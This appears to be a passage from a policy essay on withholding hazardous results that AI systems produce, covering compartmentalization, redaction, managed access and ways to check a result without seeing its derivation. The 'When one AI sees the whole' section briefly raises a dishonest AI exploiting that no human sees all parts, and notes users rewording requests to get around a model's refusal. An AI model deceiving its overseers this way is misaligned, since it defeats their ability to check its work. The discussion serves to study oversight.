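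The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger by accident. Oak Ridge kept getting a measurement wrong, and he insisted on going there to see why, although the Army wanted to keep information from Los Alamos in one place. While walking through the plant, he saw how workers were moving the material and asked whether it would explode. Feynman then inspected the whole site and found things Segrè had missed, including a large stock in one room and another just on the other side of the wall.

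A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do but not why. Feynman refused, because he thought people couldn't follow rules they didn't understand. The colonel considered this for five minutes and gave in. Once the engineers knew the reason, they formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

Feynman also describes a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months. Other things also changed. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group learned to run several problems at once. But the soldiers invented some of the new techniques themselves, and they could hardly have done so without understanding the work.

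These stories come from one man's memory, and he enjoyed telling them. Still, Oak Ridge illustrates a problem that any split can have. Neither the people who handled the material nor the officers who knew its purpose recognized the danger, and the physicists who could have recognized it were at another site. Before dividing a process, a requester needs someone who has seen all of it to list the hazards in each part. Each team needs to understand its own hazards, even if that reveals a little of the method.

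Another of Feynman's stories concerns the combiner. After the war, the Los Alamos library kept its secret papers in a vault with armed guards. An official deciding which papers to declassify got tired of walking there, so he had them all copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets at his office. Feynman guessed the combination, which opened all nine.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said that everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government replied that some of the content had never appeared in print, and that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time.

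In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government and found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in the public realm. If he was right, Morland had filled gaps between the public facts he collected. Warren thought this took expertise, because Morland had to tell relevant information from irrelevant and either ask the right questions or make the right guesses.

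Warren feared that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also requires a large industry and a group of capable scientists. He therefore treated the mosaic as a way of saving time, and a reconstruction exercise also measures time saved.

His injunction did not keep the secret for long. Parker (2023) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and one newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and the magazine published the article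 in November.

These events support Morland's claim that an outsider could assemble the concept, but they don't show that many people would have done so unprompted. Hansen and the physicists already knew that a magazine writer had succeeded and that the government took his result seriously. Like the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment, the physicists' letter was hazardous even though every source it named was public.

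### When one AI sees the whole

If an AI produces the method and human teams each receive a part, the AI can do much of what Groves did, such as deciding what each team needs and checking that the parts fit. An AI with access to every compartment might have put Szilard's "two two's" together, or noticed the two stocks of uranium on either side of a wall. It could warn the storekeepers without describing the rest of the project and answer their questions, although many such answers would gradually reveal the method.

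But Groves kept much of his overview in his head, while the AI's is also stored in files, and the prompts, drafts and answers for all the teams may sit on a single server. The operators can run a separate copy of the AI for each team, give it only that team's documents, and encrypt the central record with a shared key. Telling the AI not to discuss the other parts is a weaker safeguard, because a persistent employee may find a wording that gets around the instruction.

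Separate copies solve only part of the problem because each one keeps the ability that produced the method. A copy that knows one part and the general goal may be able to work out the rest. If its users can ask it anything, they may be able to get the whole method without stealing a document. Teams in a hazardous field may need a weaker model for daily work, or one that answers only questions about their own part.

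If only the AI sees all the parts, no human can tell whether they add up to what the requester asked for, and a dishonest AI could exploit that. Letting one trusted person see all the parts adds about two percentage points of risk in the insider model, which may be worth accepting.

### When outsiders use AI to join the parts

An outsider with a capable AI needs fewer parts. In the insider model, his chance of success is 0.6% if he needs all three parts and 9% if his AI can infer any missing part from the other two. If it can infer the rest from any single part, his chance is 45% and the split achieves nothing.

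Warren regarded expertise and good questions as real obstacles to assembling a secret, and an AI can supply some of both. It can also read far more of the public literature than Morland could. The officials were being deliberately pessimistic when they assumed that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released, but that assumption is becoming fairly accurate for an ordinary outsider with an AI.

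How well AI can reconstruct a result depends on the field. Splitting a report on a software flaw among several teams would give little protection once the patch was public, but agents still fail to reproduce most scientific papers even when they have the whole paper. Neither fact shows how well an AI can infer a missing part of a result from the other parts.

Before handing out the parts, a requester can test whether someone holding some of them could work out the rest. She gives an agent two of the three parts and the relevant public literature, and asks it for the third. She then repeats the test with each of the other pairs and with each part alone. If the agent succeeds with a pair, she should move the boundary between the teams or plan for something closer to 9% than 0.6%.

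## Redacting the derivation

Redaction gives every outside reader the same version of a result, and the requester decides what to leave out, whereas splitting gives each team a different part. If an AI produces the result, she can ask for only the redacted version from the start, so that the AI never writes the hazardous part down. But then she has no full derivation to consult if doubts arise later. If she expects to need it, she can ask for both versions, encrypt the full one and split the key among custodians.

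Blacking out words in a finished report is riskier than writing a new version from only the permitted facts. A reader may be able to guess the missing words from the length of a gap, a leftover reference or a column of figures that no longer adds up. A new version avoids most of these clues.

### From a missing number to complete silence

Suppose the AI has written a full report on a new heat-resistant alloy. The smallest redaction removes only the exact settings, such as furnace temperatures and times. A reader still knows the ingredients and the steps, and knows that they work, so he can search for the right settings. If there are five settings, each with 40 values worth trying, he needs at most 200 trials when he can adjust them one at a time. If the best value of each setting depends on all the others, he may need 40⁵ trials, or about 100 million. Removing the settings therefore protects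 best when they interact and each trial is slow. It also means that honest engineers can't reproduce the alloy exactly from the report, and when a batch fails they can't tell whether the mistake is in the report or in their own work.

She can also remove the data. Readers can still estimate many of the measurements from the remaining averages and charts, and anyone with the equipment can measure again. Honest readers, however, can no longer check the data for errors or reanalyze it. In biology this level can matter more than all the others, because a genetic sequence is a measurement that may also serve as instructions. The ranking from least to most is therefore only rough, and the requester has to consider what each item would let a reader do.

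If the code is withheld, a reader with a clear description of the method can still write their own. This takes time, and AI agents in the RECLAIM benchmark usually failed at it. Honest users lose access to the small choices that researchers seldom mention in their papers, and mistakes in the code can go unnoticed.

If she withholds the method as well, the reader has only the result and perhaps some evidence that it is right. He can still work backwards from the result, as attackers work backwards from a software patch to the flaw it fixes. A laboratory can analyze a sample of the alloy and find its composition, but not how the AI chose it. Other engineers can't apply the method to their own problems, and they need another way to check the result.

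At most, she can conceal that the result exists. Even that may not be enough, because people can notice when publication stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb program. Complete secrecy is also worst for defenders, who can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of.

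### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*. Both teams had shown in the laboratory that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, which nobody had been sure of before.

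The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel with no power to stop publication, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the warning to be public so that countries could prepare. The government announced this advice on 20 December 2011. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements.

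The government said it was working on a way to give the redacted details to people with a legitimate need, such as the laboratories that watch for dangerous flu strains. In February 2012, before the government had a system in place, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because laboratories needed the findings urgently and a system for sharing them would have had to satisfy the laws of many countries. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the teams had not used novel methods. This was expert opinion, and nobody had tested it by trying to reconstruct the missing details.

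The number of recipients was a problem too. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking the secret, as assumed for the thirty insiders, sharing it with a hundred people in scattered laboratories would give it about an 87% chance of leaking.

Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, told CIDRAP News (2012), an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that he was disappointed by the Geneva group's opposition to redacted papers. But at the end of March his board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications.

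NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that the details could help laboratories recognize dangerous strains. Members also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, which could damage cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from the data soon.

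The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it may appear. By then, both teams had rewritten their papers, and the board had heard unpublished field data and security information. It still said that Fouchier's paper should not add any information that would let someone build a more dangerous virus than the one he described. It also pressed the government to create a controlled-access system. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from surveillance laboratories as well as attackers.

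The government accepted the new advice on 20 April, and the two journals published the papers in May and June. The details had stayed out of print for about half a year after the December announcement.

Officials then turned to an earlier stage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a February 2013 framework that required a high-level review before the government funded such experiments. One condition was that researchers expected to share the results broadly, so a project whose findings would need redaction would have struggled to qualify. The board had similarly noted in March that the time to identify such problems is early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. Someone who asks an AI for a derivation can likewise choose the form of the answer before sending the request.

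### A toxin with no known antidote

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, found in a baby with botulism. They reported that none of the available antitoxins worked against it, and they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. According to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, they planned to publish the sequence once an effective antitoxin had been developed. In an editorial, David Relman, a member of the US biosecurity board, supported the strategy but warned that its benefits were temporary because the data would eventually spread. He also observed that policymakers still had only two options, unrestricted publication and formal classification.

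Other scientists soon objected. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011. At a meeting in May 2012, federal officials asked for it again so they could test it against stockpiled treatments. The CDC received it only in January 2014. The California department had told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision to withhold the sequence, but later admitted this was untrue.

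Once the CDC had the strain, its tests showed that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported by December 2014. The toxin was apparently a hybrid of two known types. After hearing the CDC's early results, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence that same month, and the full study followed in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP News that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin, but she called that a guess. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016) still maintained, in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, that existing antitoxins were too weak against this toxin.

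Most of the delay in testing the antitoxin came from the refusal to share the strain, not from the gap in the published papers. The CDC waited more than two years for the strain, then took less than a year to find that the antitoxin worked. If it had received the strain in 2011, it might have known this before the papers came out, and the California team would have lost its main reason for secrecy.

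Withholding the sequence also caused problems. Outside experts couldn't check whether the toxin was new. One of them, Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School, suspected that it was a hybrid and said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Government scientists had to sequence the bacterium again. For more than a year, anyone looking for a weapon could read that a toxin without an antidote existed, an alarming claim that the sequence might have helped to correct.

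The team had made release conditional on somebody showing that an antitoxin worked, which outsiders could hardly do without access to the material. For two years, the people best equipped to do it couldn't get that access. One reviewer of the original papers had suggested publishing the full information after a year or two. A fixed date might have avoided the deadlock.

Withholding the sequence also meant controlling every copy. Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, worried about hackers, so the team deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off hard drives. He also told the journal's editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. Someone at a public institution who asks an AI for a full report could face the same problem.

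Reviewing the affair in 2015, Keim praised the journal for warning people of the danger while redacting what an attacker would need, but he thought the scientists should have shared the strain sooner and shared the sequence in confidence. He suggested having a neutral third party hold the data, or giving the restriction an expiry date, to keep researchers from using secrecy against their rivals.

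### Managed access in the Paraphrase Project

Ten years later Microsoft tried something close to Keim's suggestion. In late 2023 its researchers Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann began studying whether freely available AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA companies' screening software would miss them. The tools succeeded in computer tests. The researchers told the companies and other specialists, but not the public, and then spent ten months developing tests and fixes with their partners. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They reported that the fixes greatly improved detection, but not that they caught everything.

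Microsoft therefore kept the weakness secret while companies repaired their software, then withheld only the sensitive data and code. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains how outsiders can get the withheld material.

1. A researcher applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization, and states her identity, affiliation and intended use.
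2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. If it approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.
4. She then receives data or code from one of several tiers, which run from low-risk summaries to complete software.

The rules provide for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before. If so, it took thirteen years to get something like the controlled access that the US board called for after the bird flu dispute.

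IBBIS is a third party, but it has some stake in the paper. Tessa Alexanian, who works there, is the paper's second author, and Microsoft pays for the program. A critic who wants the data to challenge the paper has to apply to an organization that helped write it. An independent appeal or a published record of decisions would reduce this conflict of interest.

IBBIS does not appear to have published how many researchers have applied since October 2025, how many it refused or how long decisions took. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the system admits honest critics or has ever stopped anyone dangerous. A low number of requests could mean either that few people need the material or that the procedure puts them off.

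While the project was still secret, its members had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says they reasoned that someone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Keeping the secret from such people gains little, and they may be able to help with the repair. Any redaction can be tested the same way, because it protects only against readers who couldn't quickly produce the withheld part themselves.

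Managed access has since spread from documents to AI tools. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers of access based on a tool's risk, balanced against fair access for researchers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses their proposal alongside a related one for biological data, and raises doubts about the cost of upkeep and about academic incentives. A follow-up post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), asks how the data proposal would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Vaccine makers started work within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, so a two-week approval process would have been a serious delay.

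AI companies also control access by contract. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* limit each customer to the approved uses described in its application, and an outdated or inaccurate intake form counts as a material breach. OpenAI can then end the customer's access, but the customer keeps what it has already learned.

### How long secrets have lasted

| What was withheld | Start of the count | Time until outsiders had it | How they got it |
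|---|---|---|---|
| The design criteria of the DES cipher | Publication of the cipher, 1975 | About 15 years | Researchers rediscovered the attack that the criteria guarded against |
| The weakness in SHA-0 | Release of the repaired version, 1995 | 3 years | Researchers found what was probably the same weakness |
| The botulinum sequence | Announcement of the toxin, October 2013 | 14 months | Government scientists sequenced the bacterium again and published the result |
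| Google's quantum circuits | Announcement of the result | About 2 months | Outsiders reconstructed them |

In all four cases, outsiders knew there was something to find and where to look, and people with the right skills wanted to find it. The times differ partly because the obstacles differed. Academic cryptographers had to develop new theory to understand DES and SHA-0. For the botulinum sequence, the obstacle was obtaining the bacterium, and any laboratory that had it could have done the sequencing in far less than 14 months.

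Four cases are too few for a reliable average. The sample is also biased, because a secret usually enters such a table only after it has come out. Suppose people withheld 100 methods ten years ago, and outsiders take 20 years on average to recover one, with the same chance of success each year. About 39 methods would have come out by now, after an average of 4.6 years. Someone who looked only at those 39 would conclude that secrets last less than a quarter as long as they do.

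Counting the secrets that are still safe corrects the estimate. The 39 exposed methods stayed secret for about 180 years in total, and the other 61 have lasted 610 years so far. Dividing the total of 790 years by the 39 exposures gives the right answer, about 20 years. But outsiders can't make a complete list of secrets that have held. The restricted part of the Paraphrase Project is a rare public example, and it would be listed as having lasted "at least a year" so far.

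The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it records when knowledge became public. An intelligence agency that worked out the reasons behind DES in 1980 would not have announced it, so an adversary may have recovered a method long before the date in the table.

### When research speeds up

AI can shorten these times, but not all by the same factor. Let *T* be the time that rediscovery would otherwise take, *f* the share of it that AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The new time is

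*T*′ = *T* · (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and this applies to 90% of the work behind a secret like that of DES. A fifteen-year delay would shrink to a little under three years. In the botulinum case, if most of the 14-month delay came from waiting for a sample and AI could speed up only 20% of it, the delay would shrink to about eleven and a half months, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below eleven.

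The formula assumes that someone is searching for the secret. Many secrets probably last because few people have both the skill and the interest to look for them. AI makes searching easier, so more people may try. If each searcher works independently and has the same chance of success every month, ten times as many searchers will find the answer in a tenth of the time on average, even if none of them works any faster.

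A redacted AI deliverable is also vulnerable because a reader may have access to the same AI and can ask it to fill in the gap in the report. The company that runs the AI may be able to block such requests, but nobody can enforce a refusal on an open-weight model of similar ability.

How long the derivation must stay secret depends on how long the defense takes to develop. The Paraphrase team needed ten months to develop its tests and fixes. A vaccine or antitoxin may take longer, since people have to test and manufacture it, and AI can speed up only part of that. The worst case is a derivation that can be done entirely on computers for a danger whose remedy requires laboratories and factories, because AI may help others work out the secret within weeks while the remedy still takes months.

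When the requester repeats her reconstruction exercise with newer models, she may find that a widely available one can recover the withheld part. Continued redaction then mostly slows down honest readers. She should give the material to the people building defenses, if they don't already have it, and consider publishing it.

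## Checking a result whose derivation is withheld

Anyone who receives a result without its derivation needs some other reason to believe it. An engineer with a recipe for an alloy can test it by casting a sample and heating it to 1,100 °C, but someone told only that a cipher is weak or a theorem is true has no such test. She needs separate evidence, which shouldn't teach her, or anyone who steals it, how to get more results like it.

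### What checking costs with everything in hand

Checking can be slow even when nobody withholds anything. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks of its type but still completely impractical, because the defender would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

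The model took about a week and roughly $100,000 of computing to find the attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic puts the human effort at several hundred hours, including the time its staff spent learning the necessary cryptography and writing the paper. Specialists would probably have been quicker, but these researchers had the complete method and the model's written reasoning, which a reader of a redacted version would not have had.

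Two other attacks from the same project were much easier to check because they run from start to finish. One reduces the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The other recovers the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers can test the LEA attack without following the mathematics, by picking a random key and seeing whether the program finds it.

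An outsider could run the same test without seeing the program. She would pick a key far too long to guess, encrypt the messages the attacker asked for, and wait for him to name the key. She would learn that he can break the weakened cipher and how much data he needs. His choice of messages might hint at the method, but it would tell her much less than the paper.

### Testing on random inputs

This kind of check works for any program whose answers the checker can confirm in some other way. She draws inputs at random, runs the program on them and compares its answers with the right ones. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, it passes *n* independent tests with probability

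(1 − ε)ⁿ

Google ran 9,024 tests in the case described below. With that number, the chances are as follows.

| How often the program is wrong | Chance that it passes all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | Less than 1 in 10³⁹ |
| 1 input in 1,000 | About 0.01% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | About 41% |
| A single 64-bit input | Practically 100% |

Random testing is very good at ruling out frequent errors but useless against the kind of fault a saboteur would plant, which would appear on only one particular input.

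The owner can let a checker test the program without revealing any of its derivation by keeping the program and returning only answers, although a patient customer could still train an imitation on those answers. If the checker receives the program itself, she can study its code.

Random testing takes little effort when a computer can produce both the answers and the corrections. Testing a physical object this way is expensive because each test may destroy a sample. Many of the questions people ask an AI are ones they have no independent answer to, so they can't check the AI's answer by comparison.

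The checker also has to choose the inputs after the owner has fixed the program. An owner who knows the tests in advance can make a program that passes them and fails on other inputs.

### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

A *certificate* is data delivered with a result so that others can check the result mechanically. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not prime. If it also gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them, without learning how the AI found them.

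For most theorems the certificate is a proof. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small program that checks every step. As with Yudkowsky's proof checker, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Somebody still has to read the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it uses, because a careless definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

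Two OpenAI releases show why a machine-checkable proof matters. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research-level problems and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). That summer it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose ten results solve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems, and put Lean versions in a public repository. In *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that each result cost less than $2,000 to find, and remarks that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

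In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. If just 100 of those results each took 300 hours to check, about as long as the AES attack did, the total would be about 15 working years. Few mathematicians will volunteer for this, so many of the results may stay in doubt until a person or an AI formalizes them in Lean.

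A Lean proof reveals its whole derivation, including the steps a journal article would skip. It is tedious for people to read, but an AI can probably turn it back into ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians seldom mind, since few theorems are dangerous. If a proof would teach a hazardous method, its owner needs a way to keep it secret while showing that the checker accepted it.

### Fingerprints and dates

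In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and gave the solution two years later. The anagram kept others from using the law in the meantime, and the solution then showed that he had known it by 1676.

A hash commitment, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, lets the owner of a document of any length keep it private and later prove that he already had it. He first publishes the document's fingerprint, made with a hash function such as SHA-256. When he releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that he had exactly this text on the earlier date.

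A commitment takes almost no effort to make, but it does not show that the document is true, since any text can be hashed. An owner can also commit to ten contradictory predictions and later open only the one that came true. If a document is short, a reader may be able to guess its contents and check the guess against the fingerprint. For a document that contains only a yes or a no, the reader needs to compute just two fingerprints to see which one matches. The owner should therefore add a long random string to a short document before hashing it.

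For a redacted derivation, a commitment is mainly useful later, when the requester shows the full report to a critic. If she published the full report's fingerprint along with the redacted version, the critic can check whether she has changed the report since.

### Reviewers who see everything

The owner can instead show the whole derivation to a few trusted experts who publish only their verdict, so outsiders learn almost nothing about the method. The experts can judge things that no test or formal proof covers, such as whether an experiment had a proper control or whether an argument in words is valid.

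Readers who cannot see the derivation have to take the reviewers' verdict on trust, as with the Livermore laboratory's assessment of the Nth Country design. Reviewers can reduce this problem by identifying the document they read by its fingerprint and stating what they checked and what they did not.

It helps if some reviewers want to find a mistake. Anthropic consulted academics about its cryptographic results and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners. It also sent the HAWK attack to HAWK's designers in June, before publishing it. Few people knew the scheme better or had a stronger motive to refute the attack.

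Each reviewer is another person who can leak the derivation. At the 2% chance assumed earlier for each insider, three reviewers add a risk of about 6%. Reviewing also takes time, perhaps hundreds of hours if the result is as hard as the AES attack. And in a new and hazardous field, the people competent to check a method are usually also those best able to use it.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

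A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proposal for inspecting nuclear warheads applies this idea to physical objects.

Suppose a country has agreed to dismantle some warheads. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead, but the owner can't let her learn its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing the object with a reference warhead that she already accepts as genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile. Detectors behind each object count the radiation that passes through it. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner disguises them. The following is a simplified version of the procedure, with invented numbers.

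1. The owner knows that a certain detector will count 300 particles behind a genuine warhead. He secretly loads it with 700 counts beforehand, so that it will end at 1,000. He does the same for every other detector, with a different number for each.
2. He prepares two such sets. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object.
3. If both are genuine, every detector reads 1,000. The inspector knew this number in advance, so the readings tell her nothing about the design.
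4. If the object is a dummy that lets 350 particles through, the detector reads 1,050. The owner could hide this by loading 650 instead, but only in the set that ends up behind the dummy. If the inspector assigns that set to the reference, it reads 950 and exposes him.

The cheat escapes detection half the time in one round, and about once in a thousand times over ten rounds. The secrecy requires elaborate handling rules, because the inspector must trust detectors whose starting values she can't see. The procedure shows only that two objects match, so it helps only if she has a reference she trusts.

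A person can use cryptography to produce a short string that proves to anyone that they know a secret input accepted by a public checking program. If the program is Lean's proof checker, they can show that they have a proof of a theorem without revealing it. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built such a system in *zkPi*. SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner* reports that the National Security Agency gave the paper the award, and notes that a proof about a secure system may itself contain sensitive information.

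zkPi does not yet handle all of Lean. Among other things it leaves out quotient types, which let mathematicians treat different objects as equal, much as a clock treats 1 and 13 as the same hour. A related system is closer to the needs of programmers. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, in *ZKSMT*, start from the fact that one can often reduce the safety of a program to the truth of a long logical formula, and they prove such formulas in zero knowledge. With a tool of this kind, a company might show that its repaired library never writes outside its own memory and still keep the proof secret. If the formula describes the library in detail, though, publishing the formula would reveal much of the code.

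### Google's hidden circuits

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web depend on *elliptic curves*, on which you can add two points to get a third. A private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point to itself *k* times. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the point to *k*. A large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one. How large it must be depends on the *circuit*, the list of elementary operations it would carry out. Researchers measure a circuit mainly by its *logical qubits* (error-corrected units of memory) and its *Toffoli gates* (the resource-intensive operations).

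In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. This was a roughly tenfold improvement on the best earlier design, by a measure that combines memory and time. Google, where most of the team works, had published its circuits for similar attacks before, but this time the team kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

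The proof covers only the most expensive step of the attack, the addition of two points. For the version that saves qubits, it shows that the authors have a circuit with a certain fingerprint that

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates (counting a close relative as well) and 17 million operations in total, and
- adds points correctly on all 9,024 inputs in a test set derived from the circuit itself.

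A similar statement covers the other version, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

A well-known formula leads from this step to the whole attack, which needs 28 such additions and some table lookups. With 2.7 million gates for each addition, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

and the attack needs 16 more qubits than the addition, 1,191 in all. The proof does not cover the claims that worried the public most, that the attack would take about nine minutes and run on fewer than half a million physical qubits. Those depend on assumptions about hardware, which physicists can debate without seeing the circuit.

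The authors made the proof in these steps.

1. They wrote a checking program and published it. Its secret input is the circuit.
2. The program computes the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint and outputs it with the claimed limits.
3. It feeds the circuit's bytes into a second hash function, which generates the 9,024 test inputs. The authors can't pick easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes them all.
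4. It simulates the circuit on every input, compares the answers with ordinary point addition, and counts the gates.
5. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or any count exceeds its limit.
6. The authors ran this program on SP1, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*. SP1 simulates a simple processor, records its state at each of several billion steps, and produces a proof that every step followed the rules.
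7. That proof doesn't hide the input, so SP1 wraps it in a second kind of proof, called Groth16, which does.

This was possible partly because an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit. Most quantum circuits of this size can't be simulated that way, but this one performs point addition, an ordinary calculation, on many inputs at once. Shor's algorithm also tolerates a few errors. If 1% of the points are wrong, the attack fails at most 1% of the time, so it was enough to show that the circuit is nearly always right.

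The authors admit that the statement reveals two facts about their design. Point addition runs as a reversible version of an ordinary calculation, and the attack uses "windowed" arithmetic, which handles several bits of the key at once using a table. They argue that neither fact would surprise an expert, because every earlier attack on elliptic curves performed point addition this way and all recent ones used windowed arithmetic.

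They also point out an irony. Groth16 itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof.

### A forged proof

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof, forged without a quantum computer, of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted it.

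The forger, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits, had read the public checking program and found two mistakes he could exploit. The program didn't confirm that each operation in the circuit was of a permitted type, so an invalid code could make it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. His circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and output of a gate. This let him erase qubits, which quantum circuits can't do with such gates, so no quantum computer could have run his design.

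The gate count of zero showed that the proof was forged, but Ryan could have set the count to any number. If he had claimed 2 million, experts could not have told his proof from proof of a real advance. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits accepts that Google's scientific claims still hold.

The cryptography correctly showed that the checking program had accepted a secret input, but the program accepted inputs it should have rejected. Ryan suspects that Google turned off some safety checks to save money, because each extra instruction makes the proof more expensive. He thinks zero-knowledge systems shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. He could find the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions. An owner who withholds a derivation should therefore publish everything about the check.

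Readers must also take the fingerprints partly on trust. Google changed them when it revised the paper in April, because it had switched to hashing the circuit files directly. Google says the circuits are identical, but outsiders can't confirm this until they see the files.

An owner can try to get a faulty circuit through the tests by repeatedly adding operations that cancel out, since each change to the circuit's bytes produces new test inputs. This would take more than 2¹³⁰ attempts if the circuit is wrong on 1% of inputs, but only about 8,300 if it is wrong on 0.1%.

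*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest to shrink the point-addition circuit, in which contestants searched for lucky tests in this way. The contest copied Google's way of choosing tests, and contestants could vary 48 bits without changing what their circuit did. By the formula above, searching all the variants could hide an error rate of about 0.37%. An adapted version of the best circuit was right on 99.809% of 100,000 fresh inputs, and the original did about equally well. A circuit with that 0.191% error rate would pass all 9,024 tests about once in 30 million tries, yet the original had passed. In 19 of the 400 entries that Long and colleagues classified, the main change was the search for lucky tests.

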